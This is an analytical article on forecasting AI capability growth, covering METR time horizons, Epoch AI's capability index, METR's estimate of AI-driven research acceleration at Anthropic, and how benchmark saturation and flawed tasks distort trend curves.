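Every term in the sum shrinks over time, so percentage growth falls throughout, even before the first inflection point, though the fall is at first too small to notice. When the inflection points are far apart, the sum is roughly the number of methods that still have most of their growth ahead of them. The table shows a stack of four methods whose capability initially doubles every four months.

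| Stage | Methods with most growth still ahead | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first inflection point | 4 | 4 months |
| Between the first and second | 3 | 5.3 months |
| Between the second and third | 2 | 8 months |
| Between the third and fourth | 1 | 16 months |
| Well after the fourth | 0 | No further doubling |

Exponential growth therefore cannot continue unless researchers keep adding new methods. Ge and colleagues interpret METR's forecast as an implicit prediction that new methods will keep coming. They think this is a sensible extrapolation, since breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, but not a guaranteed one.

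The theorem leaves out a feature of the paper's second model that matters for the historical record. In the theorem, all the methods contribute to growth from the beginning, including those whose inflection points are far in the future, so the growth rate can only fall. In the second model, reasoning enters as the factor 1 + γ₂ · r(d), which stays near 1 until reasoning becomes useful, then climbs and settles at its maximum. A new method of this kind can raise the growth rate for a while, so the second model, unlike the theorem's simplified stack, can accommodate a speed-up around 2024 like the one in METR's data.

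The second model's version also indicates how much new methods would have to contribute. If they supplied all the growth and one arrived every two years, each would have to multiply horizons about elevenfold to keep them doubling every seven months, or about a hundredfold for a doubling every 3.6 months. Each method could contribute less if new ones arrived more often, and a method that kept improving for many years could fill a longer gap.

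METR had raised a similar possibility before the Wharton paper. Kwa and colleagues suggested that the faster growth since 2024 might come from training that rewards models for completing tasks with many steps. They thought more of this training would probably keep growth above its earlier pace, but that it might instead give only a one-time boost, with growth slowing once the easiest gains ran out.

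### The curves against later models

Some evidence against the single sigmoid was available before the paper appeared. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its results page on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date, but Ge and colleagues did not include it. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) puts the model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, above the sigmoid's four-hour ceiling. The 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so this result alone couldn't refute that ceiling.

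The 80% time horizon, a more demanding measure than the 50% horizon, gave some support at the time to the idea of a plateau. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* noted that the model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, slightly below the 32 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Opus 4.5 had improved mainly on longer tasks. But both models came out in November 2025, so the comparison covers too short a period to show a trend. METR also reports that 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends over the whole record.

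On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the preprint's date, METR added Opus 4.6. Its horizon of about 12 hours is three times the sigmoid's ceiling. Differences in method cannot explain a gap that large. METR measured Opus 4.6 on its January tasks, which had raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by 55% brings it to a little over six hours, about half of Opus 4.6's horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that capping task lengths at eight hours would reduce 50% horizons by 10 to 15%, which would still leave Opus 4.6 above ten hours.

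Linear growth fits the data no better. Horizons rose by about 12 minutes a month between o1 (39 minutes, December 2024) and GPT-5 (137 minutes, August 2025). At that pace they would have reached 12 hours in the second half of 2029, but Opus 4.6 reached that level six months after GPT-5.

The second model is harder to judge because its curve was meant to stay close to METR's exponential until July 2026. If horizons had doubled every seven months from o3's 110 minutes, they would have reached about five hours when Opus 4.6 came out and about eight hours by early July. Opus 4.6 was already at 12 hours. METR's original trend was therefore also too low, so this result doesn't favour it over the second model.

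The later results do count against the second model's plateau. At the model's inflection point in June 2026, reasoning has delivered half of its eventual gain, so it could at most double the horizon from then on. By the same rough estimate, the model's ceiling is around 15 hours, or somewhat higher if base ability could still improve. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours, though they used harder tasks, so the comparison is approximate. The doubling times in METR's data also count against the plateau. Both of the Wharton team's models imply that doubling times should have been lengthening by mid-2026, but METR's recent estimates are well below the original seven months.

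These results refute the four-hour ceiling and the claim that growth had passed its inflection point by June 2025. They also undermine the claim that METR's data do not support exponential growth even in the short term. Forecasters could fit a new sigmoid with a higher ceiling, and METR's measurements don't rule one out. But if they have to raise the ceiling whenever a better model appears, they can't use the curve to predict when growth will stop.

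Other data support the claim that growth depends on a succession of methods. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted results left out of the fit, which avoids the in-sample problem in the Wharton comparison. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. So the method that Ge and colleagues singled out did change the growth rate, but they were wrong to think it was close to its limit.

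The important question is therefore how much more improvement reasoning can bring, and the Wharton model cannot be used to answer it. Horizons rose about fortyfold between o1 and the best public models of November 2026. nostalgebraist, who attributes the industry's faster pace to a single improvement in training, would attribute most of that rise to one method. On that reading, horizons rose far beyond the Wharton ceilings without another breakthrough. Someone who sees several distinct advances in the same two years could say that new methods arrived as the theorem requires. Ge and colleagues do not define how large an advance must be to count as a new method, so their argument is consistent with either interpretation. They leave it to specialists to judge whether another advance as large as reasoning is likely.

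## The case that growth is faster than exponential

AI now does part of the research that produces the new methods growth depends on. If better AI speeds up AI research, the next improvement comes sooner and speeds up research again. The growth rate would then rise with capability instead of staying constant. In November 2026 METR published evidence from inside Anthropic about this feedback, though readers can see only part of it.

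### Feedback and doubling times

A single equation expresses the argument:

dA/dt = c · A^m

In the equation dA/dt = c · A^m, A is capability, dA/dt is the capability researchers add per unit of time, c is a positive constant, and m sets the strength of the feedback. Dividing dA/dt by A gives the percentage growth rate, c · A^(m−1). Every time A doubles, this rate is multiplied by 2^(m−1), so the next doubling takes 2^(1−m) times as long as the last.

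- If m is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. Capability keeps rising, but more slowly than an exponential. At m = 0.5, for example, it grows roughly with the square of time.
- If m equals 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential.
- If m is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. At m = 2 it gives the hyperbola 1/(T − t).

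Better AI adds research effort, but further gains get harder as researchers use up the easier discoveries. Suppose doubling A multiplies the growth rate by 2^a through extra effort and divides it by 2^b through extra difficulty. Then m = 1 + a − b, so growth accelerates only if the effect of extra effort is larger than the effect of extra difficulty (a > b).

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) asks whether the loop is strong enough for progress to accelerate when computing power stays fixed. Davidson separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then accelerate until AI far surpasses people. METR's findings made Davidson much more confident in the first claim and moderately more confident in the second.

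A small amount of acceleration adds up quickly. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, m is about 1.15. The time needed for all the doublings is

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

so infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. The table compares this series with a steady doubling every four months.

| Doublings | Total growth | Months if each takes 10% less time | Months at a steady pace |
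|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 times | 16 | 20 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 26 | 40 |
| 20 | About 1 million times | 35 | 80 |
| 28 | About 270 million times | 38 | 112 |

From the 29th doubling on, each would take less than a week. No real process can complete such a series, because some steps in research have a minimum length. Humans or AIs still have to run experiments and train the next model, and companies have to build data centres and install chips. The doubling time stops shrinking once it approaches the length of those steps. The equation can still describe the years before that point, when the difference is already large. The accelerating series reaches a thousandfold gain 14 months before the steady one.

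Time horizons could also grow faster than exponentially without any feedback. People can work on very long projects because they notice and fix their mistakes. A model that did this reliably enough might succeed at least half the time on tasks of any length, so its 50% horizon would be infinite even though its ability was finite. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubt that any finite horizon marks the point at which a company would rather give up its human programmers than its AI. They also say that people disagree strongly about how far the horizon trend should outpace an exponential, which can produce vastly different forecasts.

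### Acceleration in three measures out of four

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested four measures for acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index made from mathematics benchmarks, and an index made from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of machine-learning problems. Its researchers tried eight curves on each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola. They fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test.

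On the first three measures, a single straight line predicted worse than curves that allowed for acceleration. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. This favours a single change of pace over continuous acceleration, though not decisively. On each measure, several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

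WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, a restrictive setting that companies have not focused on in reinforcement learning. It was also a weak test for acceleration, since only about a year of its data came from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers, so companies can automatically reward models for correct ones. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

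These results support acceleration but provide little evidence about whether AI is speeding up its own development. Progress sped up around the time of the first reasoning models in 2024, when AI agents were still too weak to do much of the research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR looked for feedback more directly. Its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not test the unreleased models themselves.

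In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Most of the public evidence comes from comparing slopes on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR plotted each model's score against its date and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period. The table shows how this estimate varies.

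| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only errors in the models' scores, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 is a judgment that also draws on interviews and internal data.

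METR dated each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which may be long before any public launch. It could therefore include models that were already helping with research but that outsiders had never seen. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop) reports that including these models raised the estimate to 1.9 from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's documentation for a recent Haiku model.

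A faster pace is evidence of feedback only if AI caused it. METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a speedup of 1.7 times from AI alone, roughly 2 to the power 0.8.

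The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's researchers did not agree on AI's share. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, so the feedback in 2026 came mostly from AI helping people work faster.

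### The redacted evidence

Readers cannot check how METR estimated AI's share, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

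*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is among the most important for anyone who expects growth to keep accelerating, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind it.

Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true, but not all of the hidden evidence points the same way. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. One Anthropic researcher preferred an explanation that appears in the public version only as a "redacted non-AI factor".

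Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, and that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The two organisations relied on overlapping data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

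### How much faster researchers would have to work

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why AI must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two if it has nearly doubled the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency with which software uses it, so their growth rates add up. If each supplies half of the growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate. If software supplies two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

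Researchers also need compute for experiments, and AI does not make the chips faster. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, which makes software progress proportional to the square root of labour. Labour would then have to speed up by a factor of four to nine for software progress to be two to three times faster. Several months of faster progress have also used up easy discoveries sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate of the required factor to about ten.

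In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra finds that this matches her own figure surprisingly well, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure is also very uncertain, so the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

If hiring keeps growing at its old rate, AI's help has to keep increasing just to hold progress at double speed, because discoveries get harder sooner at that pace. Progress would keep accelerating only if AI's contribution grew faster than the difficulty of the work, meaning that a is larger than b in the equation. A doubled pace in one year doesn't show that a is larger than b.

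Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR overstates AI's contribution to that acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but companies also use compute for experiments, and Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand that as its researchers sped up. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone multiplies progress by 1.46, while doubling both labour and compute multiplies it by 2. Once Tadepalli allows for the extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

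AI arguably still deserves some credit for experiments that researchers would have been too busy to set up without it. But the distinction matters for the future because a feedback loop that works through software alone could accelerate without new chips, whereas one that needs more experimental compute is limited by how fast the company can pay for and install it.

### A jump, a new slope or neither

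A single large improvement can look like a faster trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on LessWrong, redraws METR's graph in several ways, starting from a recent slope of about 29 AECI points a year. That implies an earlier slope of about 15. A steady rise of 15 points a year plus a single jump of 14 would have produced the same total gain over the year.

The obvious candidate for such a jump is Mythos, a family of Anthropic models larger than Opus. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped at Mythos and otherwise kept the same pace. But a jump alone would leave later models improving at the old rate, and the internal models improved faster than that.

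A jump can still explain part of the acceleration. dprkay found that a step at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. Starting the new slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos became available, to give researchers time to benefit from it, raised the factor to 1.69. dprkay tentatively concludes that the pace has recently doubled but was nearer 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026. Because the error bars are wide, dprkay also thinks the apparent change could be noise.

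Another weakness is that the AECI, like the ECI, has no natural unit, so stretching the top of the scale would make recent progress look faster. METR had to assume how difficulty is distributed across tasks. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 times the old pace, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 times. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

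The scale could also hide acceleration. dprkay suggests that scores on such indices may tend to form straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to new models. Time horizons avoid this problem because they are measured in hours of human work, and they too have grown faster since 2024. But they depend on METR's choice of tasks, and the published trend does not show Anthropic's progress since October 2025 separately.

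### A single shift or continuing acceleration

Even if the pace has doubled, it may not rise further. nostalgebraist attributes the doubling of Anthropic's pace in late 2025 to the same improvement in training that doubled OpenAI's in 2024. If AI assistance had added a second doubling, the leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and nostalgebraist sees no sign of that.

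METR's staff partly allow for this, since they also thought that factors other than AI were important in late 2025. They attribute the pace in October 2026 mostly to AI, and Cotra's argument gives some support to this view, since a faster pace should be hard to sustain without more and more help. But OpenAI's progress stayed fast after 2024, at a time when agents could contribute much less, so a better training method can evidently sustain a higher pace for a long time without much feedback.

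The estimate of 1.4 for all developers is also lower than expected if AI assistance had doubled the pace across the industry. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A comparatively slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make its later acceleration look larger.

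A changing mix of companies can also make AI revenue growth appear to accelerate. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8 times in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's ten times. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, the combined growth rate rose towards Anthropic's.

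Suppose one company has revenue of 9 that multiplies by 3.5 each year, while another has revenue of 1 that multiplies by 10. Their combined revenue multiplies by 4.2 in the first year, 5.1 in the second and 6.6 in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. The acceleration ends once the faster company dominates the total. The best score across all companies can also accelerate when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

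One year of faster progress at one company is too little data to distinguish these explanations, but later data could. If Anthropic went through a single shift, its scores should keep rising at roughly the present slope. If feedback is strong enough to make m larger than 1, the slope should rise again, and other companies should speed up as their researchers gain access to similarly capable models.

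### Hyperbolas and their end dates

Without a measurement of the feedback, forecasters sometimes choose a curve that reaches infinity and fit it to past results. One did this in 2025, after METR had measured GPT-5, using the formula

h(t) = C / (T − t)^q

where h is the time horizon, T is the date at which it becomes infinite, and q sets how sharply the curve rises. With q = 1 this is an ordinary hyperbola. Fitting the same horizons with different values of q gave very different dates.

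| Value of q | Date at which the horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 |

The dates in the table are regularly spaced because the curve's growth rate at any moment is q/(T − t). The data give a reasonable estimate of the recent growth rate, r, so the time left until infinity has to be about q/r, and each increase of 1 in q delays the date by about 1/r. An exponential fitted to the same horizons had r = 1.84 a year, which makes 1/r about 198 days, close to the 181 to 196 days between dates in the table. The end date therefore depended almost entirely on q, which the forecaster had limited to small values by analogy with physics.

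Much larger values of q fitted the data better, and the error kept falling until q reached 40, where the curve is nearly exponential over the period measured. The forecaster had first reported that even the ordinary hyperbola had a third of the exponential's error. But that comparison favoured the hyperbola, because it scored both curves on the horizons, and the hyperbola had been fitted to the horizons while the exponential had been fitted to their logarithms. When a reader fitted the exponential and the curve with q = 2 in the same way, their errors were 0.107 and 0.141 respectively, and the forecaster accepted the correction. The first three dates in the table have now passed, and the longest horizon that METR reported in November 2026 was 27 hours.

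## What benchmarks can and cannot show about the shape of the curve

Forecasters on every side of this debate fit their curves to test results, but a scoring method can make steady progress seem to slow down or speed up. In the simplest case, percentage scores cannot exceed 100%, so they must eventually flatten on a fixed set of tasks, even if the models keep improving.

Suppose a model's chance of passing each task on a test is σ(a − d), where a is the model's ability, d is the difficulty of the tasks and σ is the S-shaped function from METR's horizon formula. The best model's ability starts two units below d and rises by one unit every half-year.

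| Half-years elapsed | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | |
| 1 | −1 | 27% | 15 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 3 | 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 95% | 7 |

Ability rose at the same pace throughout, but someone who saw only part of the curve could think otherwise. In the first year the score rose by 15 points and then by 23, so a person who saw only that year might conclude that progress was accelerating. Someone who started watching at 50% would see gains of 23, 15 and then 7 points, and might conclude that progress was running out. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them.

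In this example an analyst could undo the distortion by applying the formula ln(s/(1 − s)) to each score s, which gives back −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. But that works only if a perfect model would score 100%, and many tests contain errors that make this impossible. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), about 6.5% of the questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from history to genetics, contain errors, so the practical maximum is about 93%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, a gain of less than four points. Over roughly the same period, the longest time horizon METR had measured rose from about 4 minutes to nearly two hours. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test from 2025, the best score rose from 13.4% to 44.7% in little more than a year.

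### A coding benchmark near its ceiling

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of programming ability, and companies reported scores on it when they released new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how it works. Each problem comes from a real bug report or request in one of 12 public Python projects. The model sees the report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own. It passes if its fix makes certain hidden tests succeed without breaking others. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 from an older, noisier benchmark, SWE-bench. Engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three assigned to each, and OpenAI kept 500.

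The best score was about 64% in April 2025, according to a reader's comment in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). OpenAI gives the next two figures, and the last comes from a co-creator of the test, who called the benchmark saturated in the Hacker News discussion *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

| Date | Best score | Points gained per month since the previous date |
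|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 64% | |
| August 2025 | 74.9% | 2.7 |
| February 2026 | 80.9% | 1 |
| April 2026 | 93.9% | 6.5 |

In February 2026 the slowdown looked like the later part of the worked example. To find out whether it came from the models or the test, OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one case the hidden tests called a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so many correct solutions failed. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

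If those 82 problems were impossible, the highest achievable score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, and the best models of February 2026 had almost reached it. The assumed maximum changes how fast progress appears. On the ability scale in the example above, the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is a gain of 0.35 units if the maximum is 100%, but 1.25 units if it is 83.6%.

Two months later a model scored 93.9%. Even if all its failures were among the 82 flawed problems, it must have passed about 50 of them. Some of these may have been very hard rather than impossible, since a strong model can sometimes work out an unstated requirement from the surrounding code. But OpenAI had also found that the answers were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems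 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included the fact that a particular release had introduced the parameter the hidden tests required.

Flawed problems lower scores and leaked ones raise them, so the plateau of early 2026 and the jump that followed are both weak evidence about ability. The leaks also weaken one of the checks on METR's trend, in which Kwa and colleagues found unusually steep growth on SWE-bench Verified. If newer models had seen more of the leaked solutions, that could have made the growth steeper.

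OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation. A score of 80.3% is still possible because not every broken task is unsolvable. Some have tests so lax that incomplete fixes pass, which reviewers considered the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks.

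### Scales without a maximum

METR avoids a maximum score by measuring in hours of human work. Epoch AI avoids one by combining many benchmarks into the ECI, so that new tests can take over as old ones saturate.

To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs long tasks that the model fails as well as short ones that it passes. The time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but METR can measure it reliably only within the range of its tasks. When a model passes nearly everything, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the longest task, where the estimate depends entirely on the curve's assumed shape. Saturation therefore widens the margin of error. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes Joel Becker of METR as saying that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate, then 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20. METR in effect declared its tasks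 saturated in May, when it said that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

The remedy is to add longer tasks, but these are expensive. METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to do it. Longer tasks would also help only briefly. The longest in the January collection take people about 30 hours, and if horizons double every 3.6 months, raising that limit to 160 hours would keep the collection useful for about nine more months.

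The ECI works differently. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Each model has one C, and each benchmark has its own D and α. A computer finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

This allows comparisons between models that were never run on the same benchmark. Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks. On the easier one, a model from 2023 scores 27% and a model from 2024 scores 88%, a gap of three units. On the harder one, the 2024 model scores 12% and a model from 2026 scores 73%, also a gap of three units. The 2026 model is then six units above the 2023 model, and the harder benchmark is four units more difficult than the easier one. The real calculation uses about 50 benchmarks and 200 models,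 and most of the models have been run on fewer than half of the benchmarks.

Epoch AI can stretch or shift the resulting scale as it likes. It first scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and later rescaled the index so that GPT-5 scored 150. In November 2026 it reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, against a previous best of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point rise would usually take about four months.

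### The problem of units

A gain of 14 ECI points a year is about 4 points in the 3.6 months or so that METR's time horizon now takes to double. At these rates, the five points between Astra and Fable 5.2 correspond to a little more than one doubling of the horizon, though on the ECI the same step looks like an increase of 3%.

The 3% figure is meaningless because Epoch AI could have put the zero of its scale anywhere. The doubling in task length is meaningful, since a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task, but ability need not be proportional to task length.

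Suppose each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the time people need by the same factor. A child who hasn't learned the multiplication tables may take ten times as long as an adult to do a sum, and the adult might take a hundred times as long as a mathematician to solve a problem in analysis. If tasks generally behave like this, a model whose ability rises in a straight line will have a time horizon that grows exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian's results fit this fairly well. Apart from the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, they found that a task's difficulty for AI systems rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the time people need. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals therefore corresponds to ability rising in equal steps on their difficulty scale.

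One can read METR's own formula either way. It implies that

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

so the odds of success on a task of length t depend on the ratio of the horizon h to t. If β is 1, doubling the horizon doubles the odds of success on every task. Under steady doubling, the odds therefore grow exponentially while their logarithm rises in a straight line, and no measurement can show which of the two is the true measure of ability.

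Treating a model's horizon in hours as a measure of its ability also leads to odd conclusions. Opus 4.6's horizon was more than twice that of Opus 4.5. If ability were proportional to the horizon, the ten weeks between those two releases would have brought more progress than the whole earlier history of computing. Hours may still matter in themselves, because employers pay for labour by the hour. The horizon is therefore worth tracking as a rough economic quantity, but that doesn't mean intelligence or skill is growing exponentially.

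The ECI has a similar problem because its scale depends on Epoch AI's choice of an S-shaped function, σ. With this function, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as much as going from 50% to 73%. Another S-shaped function could fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. The index also assumes that the curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark.

A change in the kind of test could also distort both the ECI and the time horizon. Many of the benchmarks released from 2024 onwards test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of the reasoning models that appeared in the same period. METR's collection similarly combines single steps that take a few seconds with longer tasks that require many steps in a row. If small gains in ability produce larger gains in score on the newer or longer tasks, both measures would show a speed-up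 even if progress had not sped up. This distortion may be part of the reason both measures show faster progress from around 2024.

### Few long tasks and uncertain times

Even if hours are the right unit, the measurements may be inaccurate. The January collection has more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer as the old one, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them, compared with 6 in the old collection, so the lengths of most of these tasks are estimates.

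In its March note, METR estimated the noise in its task lengths. About 80% of individual people's times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of the experts' estimates within a factor of four. The largest values in a noisy set tend to be overestimates, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR's figures, and this inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate by how much, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured the effect and extrapolated back to zero noise. The table compares the result for Opus 4.6 with the effects of two other reasonable changes to the analysis.

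| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| One common slope β for all models | About 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |

The common slope deserves particular attention because it predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's standard fit. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this on 11 of their 12 measures. The low figure for private tasks comes almost entirely from leaving out five machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 had done far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the result. The correction for noise is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

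These changes lower the newest models' horizons most, so they reduce the estimated recent pace as well as the level. The standard horizons imply a doubling every 3.8 months between o3 and Opus 4.6, which came out almost ten months later. METR found that noisy task lengths made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. Correcting only Opus 4.6's horizon lengthens the doubling time over that period to about five months.

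In the November reanalysis by ErnestScribbler, by contrast, the doubling time barely changed even when the horizons shifted a lot. Some of its corrections also go in the opposite direction from METR's. For example, accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. The two analyses are compatible because the newest model has little effect on a trend through many models but a large effect on a comparison over a few months. Estimates of the very recent pace therefore need wider margins of error than estimates over several years.

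The similar pace of the 50% and 80% horizons is weaker support for the trend than it appears. METR warns that the two estimates are not fully independent, because both come from the same two fitted numbers. If one of those numbers, the slope β, stays about the same from model to model, both horizons must double at about the same rate.

### Four curves through the same data

The Bayesian reanalysis mentioned at the start, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tests which shape of growth best fits the data. It uses a method from school exams, where a student's result depends on the student's ability and the difficulty of the questions. Here each AI model has an ability and each task has a difficulty, which rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task but also varies among tasks of equal length. The reanalysis compares four possible curves for ability over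 time. Because difficulty is logarithmic in hours, a straight line in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon.

The four curves predicted held-out results about equally well. The table shows the average date when each curve reaches a 50% success rate on tasks of two lengths.

| Curve for ability | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
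| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Curve with a squared term | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Curve with a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

The three curves without a ceiling differ by ten months on the first threshold and by more than two and a half years on the second. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the estimated date hardly moved from the starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. The power law allows growth faster or slower than exponential, and fitting it gave no support for slower growth. Yet the curve with a ceiling fitted about as well as the others, so that result depends on which family of curves the analyst chooses.

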